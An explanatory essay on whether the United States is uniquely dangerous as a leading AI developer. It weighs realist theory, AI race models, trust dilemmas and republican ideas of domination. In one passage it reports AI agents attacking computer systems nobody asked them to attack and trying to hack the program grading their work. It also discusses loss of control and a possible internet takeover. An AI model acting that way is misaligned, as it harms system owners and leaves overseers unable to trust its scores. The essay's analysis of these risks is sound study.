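# Is the United States Uniquely Dangerous as an AI Developer?

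## What the question asks and the four main answers

The United States leads the world in artificial intelligence, and people disagree about whether that lead protects the rest of the world or endangers it. The debate compares three great powers, states able to project force and influence well beyond their own regions: the United States, China and Russia. Much of it concerns the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many participants expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. They disagree about which state, if any, the world could trust with that advantage.

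### Where the three states stand

American companies build the strongest frontier models, which are AI models among the most capable at a given time. China comes second but has more strong developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers.

Estimates of the gap depend on the measure. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind. Both figures could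 be right, since a few points on a test can take months to gain. The American advantage in computing power is clearer. In a 2026 paper, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI and describes the democracies' lead in it as substantial.

Russia trails both the United States and China. German Gref, head of the state-controlled bank Sber, a leading Russian AI developer, puts Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones and blames a shortage of computing power, according to Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports that an executive at the technology company Yandex agrees that the country lags. If Gref is right, Russia is perhaps a year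 behind the frontier, and he has no reason to exaggerate the quality of Chinese rivals. Russian businesses are turning to Chinese models, which cost less and can run on Russian infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Meanwhile, a new law puts Russia's domestic models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026).

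In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the frontier models, under a government that can buy from them, direct them or restrict them. The government is already a customer. In January 2026 The Decoder, a news site, noted that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract. The government could also direct production, for instance under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make firms put government orders first. Its best-known restrictions concern China. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) places these controls in a longer history of lobbying. Domestic restrictions are looser. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing in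 *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should have the power to block a model that outside testers find too risky. "The United States" as an AI developer therefore means a few companies and a government that might one day take control of what they make, and either could be the source of harm.

### Three meanings of "uniquely dangerous"

Someone who calls the United States uniquely dangerous may mean that it is more likely than any rival to cause harm. They may also mean that something in its politics or habits makes it dangerous in a way that no rival is. Or they may mean that it is dangerous only because it is ahead, and that any other state in its place would be just as dangerous.

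The answer can be yes in one of these senses and no in another. Suppose American companies reach superintelligence nine months before Chinese ones, and China's leaders would have used the same lead in the same way. During those months only the United States could coerce everyone else, so it would be uniquely dangerous in the sense of being ahead. It would not be different in kind, because China would be just as dangerous with the same lead.

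The right response to the danger depends on which meaning is used. If the danger comes from the lead itself, giving the lead to another state only moves the danger there, and the remedy is to share the technology or prevent so large a gap. If it comes from American institutions or habits, the world would be safer with another state in the lead.

### What makes a developer dangerous

Four factors affect how dangerous a state is: the capability of its AI, the willingness of its leaders to use it against others, the weakness of the checks on those leaders, and the carelessness of its developers. A state can rate high on one factor and still pose little danger if it rates low on the others. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei treats North Korea as a lesser risk than China because North Korea has no significant AI industry, although he considers it more repressive than most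 autocracies. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is strong evidence that its leaders are willing to use AI against others, but its models are currently too weak for that willingness to add much danger at the frontier.

The factors matter differently for two kinds of disaster. In deliberate misuse, the owners of an AI system use it to conquer, spy or repress. In loss of control, the system acts against its developers' intentions. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a small case of loss of control involving the developer OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was slight, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

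No head of government had to intend that incident. The risk of misuse depends most on the character of a country's leaders and the laws that bind them, while the risk of losing control depends most on how careful its developers are. Greater capability makes both risks worse. Comparing governments can therefore miss the risk of losing control. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei about the American lead, Bauschard (2026) asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI that is powerful enough to overwhelm every other source of national strength.

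### How the dispute arose

American fear of a Chinese lead dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer traces how that fear spread in American politics. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause American firms to fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some officials came to believe that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, might arrive soon and suddenly. They also came to believe that whoever built it first would have a permanent advantage.

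Transformer thinks this picture reflects Washington's thinking more than Beijing's. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require. This is good evidence about Chinese policy so far, but weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders would do once they saw an American superintelligence coming. The argument for an American lead rests largely on what they would do then.

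Two essays in 2024 gave the argument its present form. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a draft from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The allies would build AI quickly, deny rivals the key chips, and offer a share of the benefits to autocracies that liberalised. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military case at greater length in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*.

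Aschenbrenner begins with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years over Iraq. It destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He argues that superintelligence could compress decades of military research into a few years, so that a lead of one to three years would be as decisive as the coalition's was, perhaps even against an opponent with nuclear weapons. A dictator with such a lead could also make his rule permanent, because robotic soldiers and police would not join a coup. This is an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes nearly impossible to change. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracies because he does not know which values are right, and democracies keep ways of correcting their mistakes.

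Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would make development safer. A country two years ahead has time to stop for six months in the middle of a dangerous transition and check its systems, while a country two months ahead probably does not. He thinks a treaty would be too unstable to secure such a pause, because each side would have so much to gain by breaking out of it. He concedes that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) intends, and that it might behave responsibly abroad. He also writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist using it to crush opposition. He relies on the American constitutional tradition to restrain that temptation, and much of his case therefore depends on whether those checks would survive.

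Opposition came quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, argued that the strategy would harm American national security itself. In November 2024 the journalist Robert Wright was already discussing on Bloggingheads.tv why so much of the AI community was hawkish on China. Then in 2025 a writer on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, asked for the missing justification. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, wrote as someone with neither American nor Chinese citizenship, and accepted for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it. What, he asked, would life be like for a non-citizen under each? ("USG" stands for the United States government.)

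Several commenters favoured the United States. One pointed to American courts, elections and a free press, and to Chinese censorship, which might hide early warnings of an accident. Another noted how few Chinese organisations seemed to work on superintelligence safety, and thought it more urgent to ask which country's developers could make a controllable system than which leaders were more virtuous. Others cited the repression of the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. On the other side, one commenter thought China would be more likely to share the wealth from AGI, and another answered the charge of secrecy by saying that leading developers publish little wherever they are. Another objection was that few people ever choose between an American AGI and a Chinese one. The realistic choice may be whether China develops AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after.

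In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranked the actors he most feared would use AI to seize power: first the CCP, which combines advanced AI with autocracy and a working surveillance state; then democracies competitive in AI; then other non-democratic countries with large datacentres; and last AI companies, including his own. He put democracies second because AI tools need so few people to run them. An army of drones might carry out an unlawful order that soldiers could refuse, so he worries about too few "fingers on the button". In his June essay, he compared a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and renounce AI-powered repression. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wanted to slow development but still insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful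 AI first.

Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, how large the lead would be, and how a slightly better model would bring military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also decide wars. The main people warning of a Chinese lead also have interests at stake. Aschenbrenner later started a fund that invests in chips, energy and datacentres, and Amodei's company competes with the Chinese developers whose supply of chips he wants to cut.

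### The four answers

Aschenbrenner, Amodei and many American officials believe the United States and its allies are the safer stewards of advanced AI. In June 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest AI risk for America was China taking the lead, and Brian Mast, chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called the United States the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest (Quaggin, 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

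Robert Wright is the best-known advocate of the opposite answer, that the United States is the more dangerous, though he puts it guardedly in *Winning the AI Race Could Be Bad* (February 2026). Wright judges states by their conduct abroad. He cites a list of American attacks on other countries since 1979 and doubts that China would do more damage with global dominance than the United States, but he grants that a Chinese lead raises serious worries of its own. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* quotes a similar criticism of Amodei, that autocracy describes how a state treats its own people, while the threat to others depends on whether it is aggressive.

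A third group expects all great powers to behave alike. Structural realists explain states' behavior mainly by their relative power and the lack of any authority above them. They would predict that China or Russia, with a lead as large as America's, would act much as the United States does.

The fourth answer is that no state should hold such power while its leaders can use it at their own discretion. Amodei comes close to this view when he writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to any government or company. Philosophers who study domination object to such discretionary power even under a benevolent ruler, because they define domination as being subject to another's discretionary power, whether or not it is used. An election or a trial afterwards would come too late with a technology whose effects nobody can undo.

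## Whether all great powers behave alike

A common reply to the charge that the United States is dangerous is that China would do the same in its place. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made this argument in The Australian (2005), where he asked why anyone should expect the Chinese to act differently from the Americans. "Are they more principled than the Americans are? More ethical? Less nationalistic?" He thought they were none of these, and he expected China to seek the same dominance over Asia that the United States has over the Americas. His argument rests on structural realism, a theory of why states with very different governments and cultures might act alike.

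### Why insecurity pushes states towards power

Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist who founded structural realism, starts from anarchy, which in international relations means that no authority stands above states. No police force will help a state under attack, so each must look after itself. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz argues that a change of government cannot alter this. If every state became a democracy, there would still be nobody to enforce the peace, and no state could be sure that a friend would not later become an enemy.

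*Can China Rise Peacefully?* (Mearsheimer, 2014) builds a more aggressive version, offensive realism, from five assumptions. States are the main actors in world politics, with no authority above them. Every state has some ability to attack others. No state can be certain what another intends, because intentions are inside leaders' heads, and nobody knows who the leaders will be in five years. Survival is every state's most important goal, since a state that doesn't survive cannot pursue any other. Finally, states are rational, meaning they are reasonably good at finding ways to survive.

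These assumptions make states aggressive only in combination. A state that cannot be sure of its neighbour's intentions, and has no higher authority to turn to if the neighbour attacks, has to prepare for the worst. The best preparation is to be much stronger than everyone nearby. But the neighbour cannot be sure of the state's intentions either, so it sees this strength as a threat and arms in turn. Great powers therefore look for chances to gain power and to deny it to rivals. Mearsheimer argues that the safest position is to dominate one's own region while preventing any other great power from dominating another region.

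This argument depends heavily on states' uncertainty about each other's intentions. If all states wanted only to survive, and each knew this about the others, none would have much to fear. The argument disregards regime type for the same reason. Neighbours can learn something about a country's present leaders from its constitution, but it cannot guarantee what later leaders will want.

Mearsheimer considers the United States the theory's best example. It expanded across a continent, pushed the European powers out of the Western Hemisphere, and then helped defeat each great power that tried to dominate Europe or Asia. He expects a stronger China to copy it by developing its own version of the Monroe Doctrine, the 1823 American declaration that warned European powers off the Americas, and by trying to push the American navy away from its coast. He saw an early sign of this in July 2010, when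 Chinese protests led the Obama administration to move a naval exercise out of the Yellow Sea.

Even so, he expects the two countries to pursue the same aim in different ways. The United States began as a weak strip of settlements on the Atlantic and had to conquer land to become a regional power. China is already huge, so it can dominate its neighbours by growing rich and setting limits on what they may do.

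The theory has an uneven record of predicting particular choices. Mearsheimer predicted that Russia would join the United States in containing China. Russia has so far moved closer to China, although he was describing a time when China would be far stronger. Realists also disagree about how much their theory can explain. *Reckless States and Realism* (Mearsheimer 2009) argues that Waltz cannot explain what states do because he does not assume that they are rational. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?* (Slenzok 2025) argues that three of Mearsheimer's own five assumptions (uncertain intentions, the primacy of survival and the rationality of leaders) are either untenable or too weak to support his conclusions, depending on how one reads them.

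Waltz claimed less for the theory. He wrote that structures "shape and shove" states but do not determine what they do. He also thought structures shape the strongest state least, because when nothing outside a country holds it back, its "internal impulses prevail". Once the Soviet Union had gone, the United States faced no serious threat, and its foreign policy began to depend on what Americans happened to want. On his account, it acted in Bosnia only after Senator Robert Dole moved to make the war there an election issue.

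That concession matters for AI because a decisive strategic advantage would free its holder from outside pressure more completely than the Soviet collapse freed the United States. Mearsheimer believes that no state can dominate the whole world, because armies struggle to cross oceans and nationalism makes hostile populations hard to rule. The superintelligence Aschenbrenner describes, with robotic soldiers and police, might overcome both obstacles. Structural realism is therefore a better guide to how states would act while competing for superintelligence than to how the winner would act afterwards. The winner's conduct would depend mainly on its leaders, institutions and beliefs, which structural realists set aside.

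### Differences of government and belief

The best-known rival to structural realism is the democratic peace thesis, which holds that democracies do not fight one another. Its supporters, such as the political scientist Bruce Russett, believe that democracies can trust each other enough to escape the fear that drives Mearsheimer's great powers. Waltz accepts that wars between democracies are rare, but he doubts that democracy is the reason. When Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, in Sudan, he thinks the threat from Germany held them back. He also complains that people change the definition of a democracy to fit the thesis. Some American scholars had admired Germany's wide suffrage, honest elections and free press, but once the First World War began, the French, British and Americans decided it was the wrong kind of democracy. Peace also need not mean that democracies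 leave one another alone. The United States undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, without openly using force.

Even if the thesis is right, it does little to show that the whole world could trust the United States with superintelligence, because it concerns only relations among democracies. Michael Doyle, who revived the idea in the 1980s, found that democracies fight at least their share of wars against other kinds of state. Waltz adds that they sometimes fight to make those states democratic. The thesis therefore gives people in France or Japan a much stronger reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one than it gives people in Vietnam or Iran.

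Autocracies also differ from one another. In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Jessica Weeks (2012) argues that institutions in some dictatorships let regime insiders hold the leader to account for decisions about war. This restrains leaders more when the insiders are civilians, who tend to be more sceptical of military force than the officers who keep a junta in power. Personal dictators face no insiders who can effectively hold them to account. In a later book, Weeks calls the civilian regimes "machines" and the personal ones "bosses" or "strongmen". A University of Wisconsin–Madison profile, *Jessica Weeks*, gives Saddam Hussein and Mao Zedong as examples of the stereotypical dictator. A realist could answer that soldiers tend to seize power in countries that already have dangerous neighbours, and that those neighbours explain both the junta and its wars.

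Mao's place on that list is a reason not to treat China as one fixed type. The same party has governed the country since 1949, but its leader's power over his colleagues has varied widely. If Weeks is right, a forecast of how China would use advanced AI should depend less on whether China is an autocracy than on whether anyone inside the party could stop Xi Jinping from starting a war. The same applies to Russia under Vladimir Putin.

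Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state from 1973 to 1977, distinguished the United States from China by what each nation believes about itself. In the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training interview *Secretary Henry Kissinger* (2012), he said that Americans think their values apply to everyone, which gives their foreign policy a "missionary spirit". He said the Chinese think their values are exceptional but not open to outsiders, and want other countries to recognise and respect China's importance. In the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Former National Security Adviser Kissinger on U.S. Exceptionalism*, he called American exceptionalism "universal" and Chinese exceptionalism "cultural".

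If Kissinger is right, the United States and China would be dangerous in different ways. American leaders with overwhelming power might use it to remake distant governments. Chinese leaders would have less interest in how Brazil or Kenya governs itself, but they might punish any country that failed to show respect, and China's neighbours would be the most affected. Kissinger did not think this outlook made the Chinese pacifists. Asked whether China would renounce force in its territorial disputes, he said probably not, and added, "Nor would we."

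Kissinger's account warrants some caution because he knew China largely through its leaders. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *On China, by Henry Kissinger*, his book relies heavily on transcripts of his talks with them, and they had good reason to present their country as uninterested in converting others. Mearsheimer rejects a related claim, popular among Chinese scholars and officials, that Confucian culture makes China peaceful. He cites Alastair Iain Johnston's finding that a tradition favouring force had dominated Chinese strategic thought. He also quotes the historian Warren Cohen as saying that in building their empire the Chinese were "no less arrogant, no less ruthless" than Europeans, Japanese or Americans.

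Yet many realists also believe that ideas change what powerful states do. The New Republic's *The Unrealistic Realist*, a review of the same book, observes that realists blame America's worst foreign policy failures on its missionary exceptionalism. They could hardly do so if the balance of power alone determined how states behave. A more defensible claim is that great powers face similar pressures and often respond in similar ways, but can differ more as the pressure eases.

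### How a race can make the racers alike

The claim that all great powers behave alike can be made about AI without a theory of diplomacy. Suppose that one country's developers are careful and another's are reckless, and that both expect whoever builds superintelligence first to win everything. The careful developers must either cut their precautions or lose to the reckless ones, so whoever wins will have taken too few precautions.

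*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

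A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the enmity between them is 0.5, and the stronger team leads by 0.1. If the leader starts with a safety level of 0.6, the follower can overtake by choosing a level just under 0.5, which gives it a nearly even chance of success and so a payoff of almost 0.5. If it lets the leader win, it can expect only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. So the follower overtakes, the leader cuts its own safety to get back in front, and this continues until the follower no longer gains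 by overtaking.

That point comes when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.2. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.1, for a payoff of less than 0.1, while staying behind is worth 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The follower therefore gives up, and the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster.

With a lead of 0.4, the process stops much earlier. The leader can keep its safety at 0.8, because the follower would have to cut its own safety below 0.4 to overtake, and staying behind is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance of disaster falls to 20 percent. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster for several cases.

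| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster. Suppose that capabilities vary at random between 0 and 1, that every team knows every other team's capability, and that enmity is 0.5. The formulas in the paper then give an average chance of disaster of about 42 percent with two teams and 67 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk falls when teams know less. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and the other conditions stay the same, two teams would choose complete safety because neither can tell whether a small cut in safety would put it ahead. With five teams, the chance of disaster is still 60 percent.

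The model supports the part of Aschenbrenner's argument that says a large lead makes development safer, but it does not show that the United States should hold that lead, because the teams differ only in capability. In the model, a Chinese team with a capability lead of 0.4 would be exactly as safe as an American team with the same lead. The model also cannot prove that great powers are alike, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed this by giving every team the same payoffs.

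In the model, every team also has the same enmity, but with two teams, only the follower's enmity affects the result. The leader can always regain first place while staying safer than its rival, so both teams stop cutting safety when the follower does. The follower stops sooner if it finds the leader's victory tolerable. An American government that wanted room for safety would therefore have a selfish reason to convince Chinese leaders that they would survive an American success, and public talk of permanent military superiority over China undermines that assurance.

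The model is also hard to apply to countries because the lead that counts is the one over the nearest competitor, and a leading American company's nearest competitor may be another American company. The United States could be nine months ahead of China while its own developers were only weeks apart. The national lead would then do little for safety unless the government made the companies slow down or they agreed to. In the model, the leader also knows exactly how far ahead it is and uses all of that time for precautions, but a real leader might misjudge its lead or use it to develop more capability.

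### Whether the racers could stop

If racing is so dangerous, we might expect rational states to avoid it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that they could. It accepts the assumptions of those who want the United States to race, and argues that these assumptions count against racing. The main ones are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

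On those assumptions, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence, especially if it could disable their nuclear weapons. They might attack datacentres and chip factories before the project was complete, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons if they hoped to keep the war limited. Spying would be less aggressive, but it would reduce much of the United States' lead. If the United States made its secrets harder to steal, its rivals would have more reason to attack.

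Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might not attack a US superintelligence project, and argue that each weakens the case for racing. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they aren't racing and the United States has no need to. The United States might hide the project, but its demand for energy, chips and researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that nobody had time for safety.

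If the military assumption is right, losing control is also more likely. A decisive advantage suggests a sudden leap in ability, since other states could keep up if superintelligence arrived gradually. A sudden leap would give developers the least time to find out whether their methods of control still work. Katzke and Futerman add that whoever controlled the winning system could threaten democracy at home.

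The paper goes on to ask what kind of game the two states are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer restraint. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only for fear that the other will. Katzke and Futerman believe that superintelligence is a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to have the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, since only this order fits their argument.)

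With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. But this threshold depends heavily on the 2, the value of racing alone. If that value were 9, the required chance would rise to one in two. At 10 or more, no amount of trust would be enough. Katzke and Futerman think the value is low because even a lone racer risks war and losing control of its AI. Aschenbrenner thinks a state could gain enormously by breaking a treaty. This difference explains much of their disagreement about whether cooperation is possible.

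Fear of losing can also make racing rational for a state that knows the danger. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own system if they build it. If they hold back, they see a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence and then either lose control of it or dominate them. They consider all these outcomes equally bad. A government that cares only about national survival will then build. Inspections that cut the 20 percent to 5 would reverse the decision. The example leaves out the chance that China would go to war to stop the project, which would also reverse the decision if it were large enough.

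*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, relying less on game theory. It argues that a country that races may lose the race, start a war, or lose control of what it builds. Its account of war puts more weight on error. Inspectors cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, and existing measures of it are poor, so two governments could both enter a war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear state would lightly attack another over research that looks harmless, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

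In the same paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raise a serious objection to their own hopes for restraint. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. In the race model, such officials have an enmity above 1, meaning they would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their calculations. Evidence of the danger could not persuade such officials to stop racing, because they have already decided that losing is worse.

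Rendall and colleagues answer that even bitter rivals would benefit from some cooperation. No state gains if another loses control of superintelligence, so each has a reason to share methods of preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear to be racing for superintelligence. If so, the fear of losing is partly mistaken, and an American sprint could provoke China into racing. It would also mean that the pressure to race has not yet made the two countries behave alike.

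### What follows if they are all alike

Suppose that the United States, China and Russia have the same motives and would respond to the same pressures in the same way. People commonly draw three conclusions from this, some sounder than others.

Criticism of the United States can be fair even if all great powers behave alike. The similarity would answer a critic who said that Americans were worse than other people, but not one who objects to an American policy because it harms others. The harm is the same whether or not China would have done it too. A better defence is that a state under threat had no real choice, but by Waltz's reasoning this defence is weakest for the most powerful state, because a country with few serious threats can safely show restraint. So the further ahead the United States gets in AI, the less it can blame its conduct on its rivals.

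Another conclusion is that China would do the same with equal power. The premise largely supports this if "the same" means pursuing similar aims under similar pressure. Mearsheimer expects China to dominate Asia with less conquest than America needed. The conclusion is much weaker for a state with a decisive strategic advantage. As Rendall and colleagues note, such a state could replace anarchy with hierarchy, and anarchy was the reason for expecting states to behave alike. China might still act as the United States would, but structural realism could no longer explain why. Anyone who believes that the two would act alike, or that one would be kinder, would have to argue from the character of their governments.

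The third conclusion, that it makes no difference who leads, combines two claims. If the motives are identical, giving Beijing the same lead would only move the danger. But that wouldn't mean the leader and its rivals are equally dangerous today. If each of the three governments had a 30 percent chance of misusing a decisive advantage, and only the United States were likely to gain one in the next year, almost all of that year's danger would come from the United States.

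Even if all great powers have the same motives, the size of the leader's lead matters. In the race model, with enmity held at 0.5, a leader who is 0.4 ahead causes a disaster a quarter as often as one who is 0.1 ahead. But the larger lead would also leave everyone else less able to resist if the leader turned on them. Someone who thinks great powers behave alike therefore has reason to care how far ahead the leader is, and to want limits on the leader, whichever country it is.

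## Whether any state with weakly checked power can be trusted with irreversible technology

Nobody would need to limit the leading state if the world could trust its leaders to limit themselves. The fourth answer is that nobody should rely on this, whether the leaders are American, Chinese or Russian. What matters instead is whether anything could stop them from misusing a technology whose effects nobody can undo. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

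1. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could do grave harm to people in every country, and no later decision could undo some of that harm.
2. Nobody can be sure that the state's present leaders, and everyone who comes after them, would choose not to do it.
3. Elections, trials and other after-the-fact checks can remove or punish a leader, but they cannot reverse an irreversible act.
4. Only a prior check, which can stop an act before it happens, therefore gives other people reliable protection.
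5. So nobody should trust a state with the advantage unless strong prior checks bind its leaders.
6. No great power's leaders face prior checks that are strong enough.
7. So nobody should trust any great power with the advantage.

The first five steps do not mention any particular country. The sixth is a factual claim about Washington, Beijing and Moscow, and someone who accepted the others could still believe that one of the three governments passes the test. The first step could also be wrong, and the argument is much weaker if no lead in AI ever turns out to be decisive. The second step doesn't require a dark view of politicians, because a country can have had twenty decent leaders and its citizens can still know little about the twenty-first.

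### Power that nobody uses

The philosophers who object to discretionary power even when nobody misuses it are called republicans, in a sense unrelated to the American party. They think of freedom as not having a master. Few people would call a slave free just because his owner is kind and leaves him alone, since the owner could start whipping him tomorrow. Keeping his owner in a good mood may improve the slave's life, but it doesn't make him any freer.

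The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives this example and applies the same reasoning to an empire that mostly neglects its colony. Britain governed its American colonies lightly, but in 1769 Joseph Priestley complained that the power that could make colonists pay one penny could also "compel them to pay the last penny they have".

The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are free to the extent that nobody else has "the capacity to interfere in their affairs on an arbitrary basis". Anyone who has that capacity dominates them. On this view, a United States with superintelligent AI would dominate every other country even if it left them all in peace.

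Pettit and another republican theorist, Frank Lovett, disagree about what makes power arbitrary. For Pettit, power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control it. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. If Bob refuses to return it sooner, he is following her instructions, so he does not dominate her. For Lovett, power is arbitrary unless effective rules, procedures or goals known to everyone concerned reliably constrain it. The people subject to it need not have chosen the rules.

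Lovett imagines a society in which one group holds most of the power. The other groups are too weak to challenge it, so they ask only that it write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them. The powerful group agrees because the rules will still favour it. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he was once willing to say that even apartheid might cease to be domination, though it would still be oppression, if officials strictly followed explicit rules.

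This disagreement matters to people outside the leading state. Suppose Congress passed a law forbidding any president to use superintelligence against a country that had not attacked first, and American courts could reliably enforce it. The law would reduce the domination of Brazilians and Indonesians by Lovett's standard. It would not meet Pettit's, because they would still depend on a law that only Americans had made and could repeal. American elections alone satisfy neither standard, because they give foreigners no control over the president and set no rule for how he must treat them.

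Pettit and Lovett agree that a powerful person's self-restraint does not help. Pettit calls for external checks that remove or replace the option to interfere, and the only inner restraint he accepts is one as disabling as a deep neurosis. Neither a president's good character nor a company's promise to behave well would therefore count.

Critics think this goes too far. The political theorist Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any smaller child but, as everyone knows, only ever attacks black children. It seems odd to claim that he dominates the white children just as much. Canadians or Japanese might similarly say that American superintelligence would threaten only America's enemies. But this would protect them only as long as American leaders saw them as friends, and if those leaders changed their minds even once, an irreversible technology could do permanent harm.

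### Domination between states

A strong state can lead weaker states without dominating them. According to *Beyond consent and coercion* (Lanoszka, 2013), a weaker state is dominated when its freedom depends on the stronger state's preferences and it cannot leave peacefully by its own decision. Without domination, the stronger state acts more like someone with power of attorney. It may use coercion, but only for a purpose both states have agreed on, and the weaker state can end the arrangement.

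Lanoszka applies this distinction to Soviet relations with Central and Eastern Europe and American relations with Western Europe during the Cold War. After Hungary announced its withdrawal from the Warsaw Pact in 1956, Soviet troops overthrew its government. When France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, the United States peacefully moved its troops out of the country.

This is a serious point in America's favour, at least where its allies are concerned. A coalition like the one Amodei proposes would have to give its members the same freedom to leave. A member would have little practical freedom to leave if doing so meant losing American chips and models it had come to depend on.

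Pettit thinks that only states that represent their people have a claim against domination by outsiders. He worries that protecting an oppressive government in the same way could license "wholesale mayhem or murder". Gädeke (2016) disagrees, arguing in *The Domination of States* that whoever dominates a state also dominates its people, even if the state does not represent them, because they lose some of their collective power to decide what kind of state to have. Good results cannot make up for this, since domination is a continuing relationship and not a single act. If Gädeke is right, an American promise to free the Chinese people from one-party rule would not answer their complaint, because they would still depend on a foreign government they could not control.

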